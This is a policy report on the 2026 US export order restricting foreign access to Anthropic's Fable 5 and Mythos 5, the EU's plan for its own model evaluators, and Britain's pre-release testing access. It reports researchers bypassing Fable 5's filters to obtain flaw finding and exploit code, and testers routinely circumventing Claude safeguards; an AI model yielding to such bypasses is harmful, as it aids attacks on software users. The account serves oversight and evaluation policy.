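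The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and a French engineer working in Chicago counted as a foreign national. Many people also use a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned the law firm's clients that internal tools and automated agents could pass requests to a restricted model even if no foreign employee logged in to it directly. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of its customers' staff, and sometimes of its customers' own customers.

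On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list and to the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to the model, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

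He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

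| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | General release | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted; back worldwide on 1 July | Controls lifted; foreign partners still waiting |

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the US government on the return of other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Foreign partners no longer needed a licence, but in practice they still had to wait for the government.

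The dispute ended with better access for American testers. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff during tests, and computing power. It made no such promise to foreign authorities, although it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

### The Amazon report

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and gotten the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

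*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

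Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

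These results are good evidence that the flaws in the Amazon report were easy to find. They are weaker evidence of what the technique could have enabled Fable 5 to do on a harder target, because a weak model can match a strong one on an easy task. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos. It also says CAISI tested the safeguards in place before and after the dispute and found them "extraordinarily strong".

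The administration has said little about the evidence behind its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is compatible with CAISI's favourable view if CAISI formed that view only after 12 June. Otherwise, the department overrode its own testers or acted before hearing from them.

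The bypass also doesn't explain why the order singled out foreigners, since an American criminal could have used it just as easily. It doesn't explain the restriction on Mythos 5 either, because the public could not use that model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. The choice of law is probably a better explanation. Export controls give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' access to American technology, and the department could use that power the same day.

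Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to Fable 5 and blocks risky ones. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

### When a prompt becomes an export

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter of 12 June. Bloomberg published it four days later, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, so the legal grounds Lutnick cited are public but his evidence is not.

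BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain transactions now need a licence, without first consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

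The regulations also apply inside the United States, through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American chip designer who shows a controlled design to a German colleague in Texas is treated as having exported it to Germany. The rule doesn't treat permanent residents of the United States as foreign nationals.

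It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when its model answers a question from someone in Berlin. Rozenshtein considers whether the export is the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But customers never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include researchers needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

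Some outputs, such as working exploit code, could arguably also count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. However, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular outputs. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that he did not identify any controlled item that the models would help to develop.

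The government's case looks weakest on access, which is what the order restricted in practice. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. House members would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

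The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can transfer some of the model's abilities, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation also requires a great many queries, so it better justifies limiting heavy or suspicious use than barring all foreigners.

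Lawyers also question the two provisions in the letter. One covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that this fear has some factual basis but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on this ground. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the statute. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

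Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce's theory therefore remains untested in court, and Lutnick has reserved the right to use it again.

### A request to OpenAI

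In the same weeks, the administration also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, apparently without an export order. OpenAI had shown the government the model before launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and gave officials their names. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports.

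OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the request came two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its best models. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer that declines that route therefore has reason to expect a letter.

An informal request is also harder for foreigners to contest. Under a licence requirement, a company can at least apply for a licence and challenge the decision. A European authority that wanted access to GPT-5.6 in late June could only ask OpenAI, which had agreed to limit access to a small group.

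### "An economic opportunity, not a security risk"

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded on Sunday 14 June, agreeing that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but calling them a shared challenge. Bertuzzi's *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The next day Henna Virkkunen said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also wanted the EU to move quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

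The Commission had a point about discrimination, because the military-intelligence provision that Lutnick cited distinguishes between countries, while his order treated Belgium the same as China. But an exemption for ordinary European users might not have kept Fable 5 online, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationalities.

The Commission then held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain asked for an exception and learned that it had "zero chance". The article lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but at that point Anthropic had only offered the agency access.

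European politicians drew mostly domestic conclusions. Some lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", and French politicians wanted faster support for Mistral. The reversal on 30 June did little to restore confidence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that this volatility undercuts global safety and governance.

### Testing under an export order

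UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Its agreement with Anthropic and years of experience would not have exempted it from an order that applied to all foreign nationals. A foreign evaluator can meet every condition the developer sets and still lose access to the model within hours because the US government objects to something else. Another company's report about the filters prompted this order.

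Such an interruption could ruin a test. A foreign team that began work when the models came out on 9 June would have had three days of access before losing it for 18. A full set of runs on a hard cyber range can take weeks. Fable 5 also came back with a different classifier, so the team would have had to repeat any tests of the model's safeguards. CAISI was able to test the new safeguards before the model returned.

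The deemed-export rule would also complicate a joint test in the United States. Under the June order, a European scientist seconded to an American laboratory would have needed a licence to use Mythos 5, but her American colleagues would not. If the model's outputs count as technology, those colleagues might also need a licence to show her exploit code from a test run.

European law offers limited protection. The Commission can now order access to a model on the EU market, but it cannot waive an American licence requirement. A company that could not comply with both would risk either an EU fine or American criminal penalties.

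The letter of 26 June shows that an exemption for allied testers would be practical. Lutnick named organisations and covered their foreign staff, which avoided checking each user's nationality. He could easily have added UK AISI or ENISA. But Anthropic described the approved bodies as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Britain's failed request is the only publicly known proposal for an allied exemption in June.

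The US government does not appear to have adopted one since. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a major rule on remote access, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but it concerns foreign companies' use of advanced chips in data centres. Its summary does not mention access to hosted models or testing by allied governments. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

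Removing that control does little for foreign evaluators, who normally use a closed model on its developer's servers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as expanding the powers BIS claims over remote computing services. If Commerce wants to cut off access to a model again, it will probably send another private letter, and allied testers will keep access only if the letter exempts them.

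## The EU's plan to build its own testing capacity

On 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted the June export order, Henna Virkkunen presented a plan to give the EU its own testers. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine measures, three of which directly affect who can test or use frontier models. Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would not come with new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

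| Measure | Responsible | Deadline | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation capacity for AI models | Commission; no operator named | 2027 | No figure |
| Blueprint for access to models with strong cyber capabilities | Commission, with ENISA | End of 2026 | No figure; joint purchases possible |
| Secure test platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service | End of 2026 | No figure; participants pay their own costs |

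The plan mentions €200 million for AI and cybersecurity from two existing EU programmes, but that money is for developing security technology, not for evaluating frontier models.

### An evaluator that developers can choose

Most of the leading organisations that test unreleased models are outside the EU, and the Commission wants some of that expertise within the EU. It intends to launch a call for organisations to compete for EU support to set up an "evaluation capacity". The winner would measure what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its work must cover cybersecurity, and the Commission hopes it will also provide early warnings about risks in biotechnology.

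The AI Office would get the new evaluator's results mostly through developers. A developer that needs an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice could choose the European one, give it the model before launch, and attach the evaluator's report to its Model Report. The AI Office could then compare the independent results with the developer's own, though perhaps not until launch day.

Developers would also find it harder to claim the Code's exemption for companies that cannot find a suitable evaluator, since the EU would have paid for one. The Commission will propose criteria for who counts as a qualified evaluator, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* says it will do so by 2027.

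The plan's weakness is that developers can choose other evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies have so far preferred UK AISI because it has no regulatory power, according to *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, a Euronews article by Luca Bertuzzi reprinted by Outsourcing Today. The European evaluator would not be a regulator either, and it could not certify that a model complies with the AI Act. Companies may still be warier of testers whose stated purpose includes supporting the AI Office, which can fine them, even though the choice of evaluator should in principle make little difference to what the office learns. Developers who signed the Code must send it any available report from an outside evaluation.

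The AI Office might also be able to appoint the new body as its outside expert when it orders access to a model under the AI Act, though the plan does not provide for this. The two roles would be hard to combine, because recent contracts with developers count against an expert, and a successful European evaluator would have many of them.

The Commission has not specified who may apply to run the evaluator. It wants the evaluator to build on know-how in the member states, so a consortium of national institutes, universities and security companies seems more likely to run it than a new EU agency.

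### Staff, computers and clearances

The plan gives no figures for the evaluator's staff or computing power, but the British and American institutes offer some guide. CAISI, the American institute, has a budget of $10 million a year, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. CAISI's record suggests that a small body can do useful work, although the $10 million may not cover the salaries of evaluators from other agencies who join its tests.

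Running closed models costs little by comparison. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429. At that price, 12 runs on each of five ranges would cost about $26,000 per model, or roughly half a million dollars a year for 20 models.

Testing open-weight models takes more equipment, because the tester has to host them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, and running it takes more. The Commission hopes to offer time at the EU's AI Factories, a network of publicly supported computing centres, for testing and running models in cyber defence. It has set no deadline, and it is unclear whether the evaluator could use the centres to measure a model's risks.

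Staff are probably the scarcer resource. Zero Energy alone took UK AISI five months to build, and the AI Office's 40 AI safety staff already have to supervise developers. ENISA also supports the Commission's own cybersecurity unit, Agence Europe notes, but its staff have many other duties.

The plan doesn't mention security clearances for the evaluator's staff. They could test a commercial model without clearances, but they would have trouble obtaining the kind of intelligence that CAISI can use in classified tests, and they wouldn't be able to see classified American results. Even with clearances, they would need the US government's agreement to see those results. EU institutions depend on member states to vet people for classified work, so getting clearances could delay the evaluator's start.

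Secure premises also matter for testing. Digital Watch reported that the EU had to arrange safeguards even for ENISA's defensive use of Mythos. A body that runs models without their filters would probably face stricter conditions, especially after UK AISI's incident in July.

### The access blueprint

The blueprint will be guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for defensive use. The Commission wants it to set criteria for each type of user, including EU institutions, national authorities, critical infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. It should also contain security requirements, a common procedure for granting access, and a way for developers to tell the EU early about planned restricted releases.

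None of this will bind developers. If the blueprint had existed in April, Anthropic could still have chosen eleven American launch partners for Project Glasswing. But agreed security terms might have shortened the negotiations that kept ENISA waiting through the summer, and a Portuguese utility would have known what it had to prove to join.

The blueprint should also set out what the EU will do if a developer or "a third-country authority" restricts or withdraws access. The plan does not name the June export order, though it is a clear example. The blueprint could not restore access to a model that runs on American servers, but it could list which substitutes to use and which organisations need them first, provided that somebody has already tested the substitutes.

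The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states. A large joint contract might get Europe better terms, but it would not protect the buyers from another export order.

### A platform without models

ENISA and the JRC's test platform will let power companies, banks, hospitals and public authorities try AI tools on simulated networks. They could check, for instance, whether a model finds flaws or helps contain an intrusion without breaking the systems it should protect. ENISA will decide who can use the platform and combine the results. To save time, the two bodies plan to adapt existing cyber ranges and build new ones only for sectors that have none. Companies can lend their own ranges and may receive combined findings in return.

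However, the platform does not include access to any closed model. Participants use their own access keys, the codes that identify a paying or approved user to a developer's service, so a hospital that Anthropic has not approved for Mythos will not be able to try it there. Participants also choose their own tools and are responsible for their own methods. Two hospitals could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and ENISA would have to work out why before combining their results.

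The Commission stresses that the platform is not for judging whether models comply with the AI Act. It argues that assessing a model's usefulness to defenders and assessing the risks it creates require "different skills and resources". That is true of the analysis, but less true of the ranges. A simulated electricity network on which an operator tests a model's ability to spot intruders could also be used to test how far a model gets as the intruder. The plan does not provide for the new evaluator to borrow the platform's ranges, although they may be among the most expensive things it would otherwise have to build.

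### Progress by December 2026

The European Commission expects the evaluator to be operational in 2027, according to its press release, but its factsheet (European Commission, 2026) appears to put the launch of the call in that year. If the factsheet is right, meeting the 2027 target would require the Commission to pick a winner, and the winner to hire staff and obtain models, within months. It is unclear whether the call had opened by early December.

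The blueprint does not appear to have been published by then either, though it was not yet late. In October, ENISA and the JRC were still building the platform, which they aimed to finish by the end of the year.

ENISA also needs this kind of evidence for its own work. In its 2026 assessment, it kept the EU's cyber threat level at "substantial", but that rating did not yet include the effect of AI, which ENISA was still evaluating, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

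### How much can recommendations do?

Bertuzzi criticised the plan for offering mostly recommendations while Brussels relies on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos. He is right about access, because developers can ignore the blueprint, decline to hire the European evaluator, and refuse to give a participant a key for the platform. The plan repeatedly promises evaluation before release, but it adds nothing to the AI Office's doubtful rights over models not yet on the EU market.

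The Commission needed skilled staff more urgently than new powers. It was about to gain the right to demand access to models on the market, but it lacked people who could make good use of that right. Developers give UK AISI unreleased models without being legally required to, partly because they find its tests useful. The EU could earn access in the same way, but that takes years of competent work and a steady budget, and the Commission has not yet said how large the budget will be.

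Recommendations also make more sense for the rest of the plan, much of which is about fixing flaws. Help Net Security reports that in an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, and they don't need access to an unreleased model to patch faster.

The Commission accepts much of the criticism about dependence. It warns in the plan that Europe could remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere", and its long-term answer is to develop European ones. It estimates that this would require hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. Developing European systems will therefore not help with testing the next American model.

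The plan also does not propose a new channel to the United States. Its chapter on international partners covers the G7, the UN, NATO and the evaluation network that Britain coordinates. It promises to make model evaluation a priority in talks with "partner countries" but does not name the US.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

EU bodies can already test models with published weights, and in October they confirmed that they were testing Chinese ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, relays a Politico report citing three EU officials. The JRC was comparing the capabilities, limitations and risks of Chinese, American and European models. It ran the Chinese models on its own secure computers and had not asked their developers for special access or licences. The Commission had no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work.

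A second Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus of the JRC's tests and that the centre was also looking at possible scientific uses, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. ENISA was separately testing "a couple" of Chinese models, but its director, Juhan Lepassaar, did not describe those tests in detail. By then the agency had access to advanced models from Google as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI.

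Open weights give a tester much of what is hardest to get from an American developer. The tester can run the model as often as its computers allow, keep the same version for years, and hide its test tasks from the developer. It can also measure the model's full capability because, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out, safeguards on open models are easy to remove. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can withdraw a copy already on a European server.

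Testing open models has direct value for defence, since criminals can download the same models. Lingua Sinica, which covers Chinese media, cites researchers who consider the Chinese model GLM-5.2 "good enough" for offensive use at a fraction of the usual cost. A new European evaluator could also practise with open models to build its cyber ranges, train its staff and compare results with other laboratories before any developer trusted it with an unreleased model.

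But testing open models doesn't show what the best closed ones can do. Kimi K3, for example, did far worse on The Last Ones than the strongest American models. ENISA also can't use open models to test a closed model's filters and account checks, which run on the developer's servers. Nor do open models give ENISA early warning, because it gets the weights when everyone else does.

A tester could estimate a closed model's abilities from the usual gap between open and closed models, but progress is too uneven to rely on such an estimate. Even UK AISI, with its years of access to closed models, did not foresee the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy.

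## Britain's early access, withdrawn and restored

UK AISI already does much of what the Commission wants its new evaluator to do. Since 2024, it has tested American models before their release, although no law entitles it to access. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute, and in October a British minister announced that Britain would keep its access.

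### The memorandum of April 2024

Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Both countries had announced their AI safety institutes five months earlier. According to the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes would develop a shared approach to evaluations, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research and explore staff exchanges.

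The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the institutes would work "seamlessly" together, but the summary describes only what they "intend" to do, much like the EU–US roadmap of 2022. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", so a developer's contract with one institute could prevent that institute from showing results to the other. The summary does not mention access to unreleased models.

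That access comes from UK AISI's own voluntary agreements with developers. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told The Times that Labour would make these agreements mandatory and that he was confident President Trump would not object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. Five months later, Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question about whether the institute would get statutory powers. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). She did not commit to any new powers, and the institute still has none.

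When the American institute signed its own first agreements in August 2024, it planned to work closely with UK AISI on its feedback to the developers, according to NIST.

### Two joint tests in late 2024

The institutes soon went beyond the memorandum's plan to test a publicly available model. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December.

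The two institutes ran their tests separately but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings, which they gave to the developer before release. They tested both models on cyber capabilities, biology, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tested the safeguards, and both institutes found that they could usually get around them. UK AISI did not publish its biology results for Claude.

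For its cyber tests, US AISI, as CAISI was then called, used Cybench, a public benchmark that the international network also used in 2025. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 of its own. Private challenges take more work to build, but a model is less likely to have seen their solutions in training. The results below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

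| New model | Institute | Challenges | New model's score | Best older model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US | Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK | "Apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US | Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | UK | "Technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | UK | "Apprentice" level | 46% | 46% |

These differences are smaller than they look in percentages. On Cybench, Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best older model solved 14. For o1, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. When the American institute averaged over all attempts instead, o1's lead shrank from ten points to five.

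The two institutes' results for o1 also differ. The American figures suggest that o1 was better at hacking than earlier models, while the British figures show no improvement. Both can be right, because the institutes used different challenges. For the same reason, the results could not show whether the two institutes would get the same score on the same test. The network's 2025 exercise also left that question open.

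UK AISI's own scores also changed between the two reports. In November, none of the four models it compared scored above 36% at apprentice level. In December, it compared the same four models with o1, and one of the four scored 46%. The institute may have changed its scoring or its agent software, and chance may have played a part, so a ten-point change in a score does not always mean that the model has changed.

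The institutes acknowledged other limits. They had access for only a short period and used part of it for trial runs to find faults in their own tests. They expected users to discover better techniques after release, and they spent far less per task than a human expert would have cost. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add that they tuned their agents for Anthropic's models, which could distort comparisons with OpenAI's.

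The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their software to it. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public version. Both reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe to release.

Specialists from CISA and the NSA also read records of the American runs of o1 and commented on how realistic the challenges were. American security agencies were therefore helping to judge unreleased models 18 months before the executive order gave them a formal role.

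### Joint work since 2024

The US and British institutes continued to cooperate after the change of administration in Washington. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic fixed security problems that CAISI had helped them find. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits UK AISI as a partner in that work. The two institutes also published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

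UK AISI and CAISI do not appear to have published another joint report on an unreleased American model, but each has tested such models under its own agreements. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful" of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI also tested Fable's safeguards.

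Microsoft's May 2026 agreements with the two institutes follow this pattern. The company will work with CAISI and NIST to develop datasets and methods for making models misbehave in tests. It will work with UK AISI to study high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft says the agreements include tests of its frontier models, but it does not say the institutes have committed to testing any model together.

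### The White House request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

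Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official, whom Politico did not name, explained the request by saying that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

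A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond. In its public statement, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request, but said that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the US government and both companies.

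According to Politico, the request put Britain second in line but did not exclude it. UK AISI would still have no time to test a model before its release if the US government took the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and the developer then released the model to everyone at once.

It is also doubtful that this was always the policy. UK AISI tested Astra before its release, which fits the official's account only if the American review came first. OpenAI submitted Astra for that review, but which government received it first is not public. It is also unclear whether the institute missed any model besides Mythos 5.1. ITPro says Anthropic refused a second time in September, but that claim depends on Politico's report.

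### What Britain announced in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give models to UK AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about it.

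The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave a speech at Imperial College London. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him saying that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He mentioned talks at the United Nations and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted AI developers. The word "retain" leaves open whether Britain had lost access. The claim that Washington reversed a policy comes from the Telegraph and from Bloomberg's report on the speech, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

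As evidence of access, Narayan said the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The model was not yet on general release, and Google had given it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google had also offered the US government early access. But Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Argon test does not show that either had resumed sharing models.

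UK AISI's 1 December results, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, are better evidence in OpenAI's case, but they do not show whether the institute had the model before its release. Neither the White House nor the two companies appear to have published the terms of any arrangement. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long it would last, he said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

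### Why Britain and not the EU?

Developers give UK AISI early access partly because they can expect useful results from its technical staff. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Its staff includes former OpenAI and Google employees, as reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and its budget is about £66 million a year, according to the Greek news site Reporter. The American institute built its agents for the o1 test on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software.

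But staff numbers alone do not explain the difference. By spring 2026 the AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety, more than UK AISI had on its technical team in May 2024, although the AI Office's staff also had to supervise companies. The AI Office had also run cyber tests with UK AISI in 2025, so it had some relevant skills.

Britain's early start probably matters more. UK AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and by April 2024 it had tested publicly available models in four areas, including cyber. By the time Anthropic built Mythos, the institute could compare it with years of earlier results and tell the company how large the improvement was. A new European team would need time to build a similar record. The early start also helps explain how the institute attracted its staff, since researchers have more reason to join an institute that already has access to unreleased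 models.

Developers may also cooperate more readily with UK AISI because, unlike the AI Office, it cannot fine them. However, ENISA cannot fine them either, and it still waited months for Mythos. Developers also kept working with UK AISI after Kyle said he would make testing mandatory, though they may have doubted he would.

The evidence on security ties is mixed. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute works with "the national security community" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such expertise is part of what attracts Microsoft to government testing, and the EU has no intelligence service of its own that could play the same role. Yet these ties did not protect Britain from the June export order, which cut off even close allies (Hendrix, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, 2026). They did not prevent the September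 request either. They may have helped Britain reach an understanding with Washington within weeks, but Narayan publicly credited political meetings.

UK AISI's staff, experience and lack of regulatory power help explain why developers want to work with it. These factors stayed the same between August and September 2026, but if Politico is right, the US government changed what it wanted.

### Depending on two permissions

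UK AISI therefore needs consent from the developer and, in practice, from the US government, and it cannot compel either to give it. The September request apparently involved no licence requirement or formal order, so Britain had no legal decision to challenge. The 2024 memorandum was little help because neither institute had promised in it to obtain models for the other.

A British law requiring access would have helped UK AISI if the White House had informally asked a developer to withhold a model. The developer could have replied that it had to give UK AISI any model it planned to sell in Britain. The law would have helped less against a formal American order, which would force the company to choose which country's law to break. It might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic initially kept that model inside the United States. The EU has the same problem with models that developers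 keep off its market.

Even a short suspension does harm that later access cannot undo. UK AISI could test Mythos 5.1 in the months after its launch, but the findings would come too late for Anthropic to fix the model before its first customers had it. The institute would also have a gap in its record of how quickly cyber capabilities improve.

Relying on goodwill had one advantage, speed. Britain announced continued access less than three weeks after Politico's report, without passing a law or going to court. But it took a minister's lobbying and talks at the United Nations to keep access that had been routine in the summer. If European testers lost access in the same way, the Commission, which was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October, would have to seek a similar favour from Washington.

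## France's G7 proposal and the exchange of incident information

France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, wanted all seven governments to test advanced models together and share information about incidents, but the United States would not commit. Britain dealt with the United States bilaterally that autumn.

### What governments could tell each other

An incident report describes an event in which a model caused harm or left its test environment. A useful report identifies the model, the organisations the model reached and the controls that failed. Other governments can then look for victims in their own countries, and other developers can check whether their test environments have the same weakness.

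A flaw report describes a weakness in software, such as those Claude Mythos found in operating systems. The software's maintainers need the report first. Until they have a fix, each additional reader adds to the risk that the report will be leaked or misused. Governments therefore have good reason to share news of an incident quickly but withhold the details of an unrepaired flaw.

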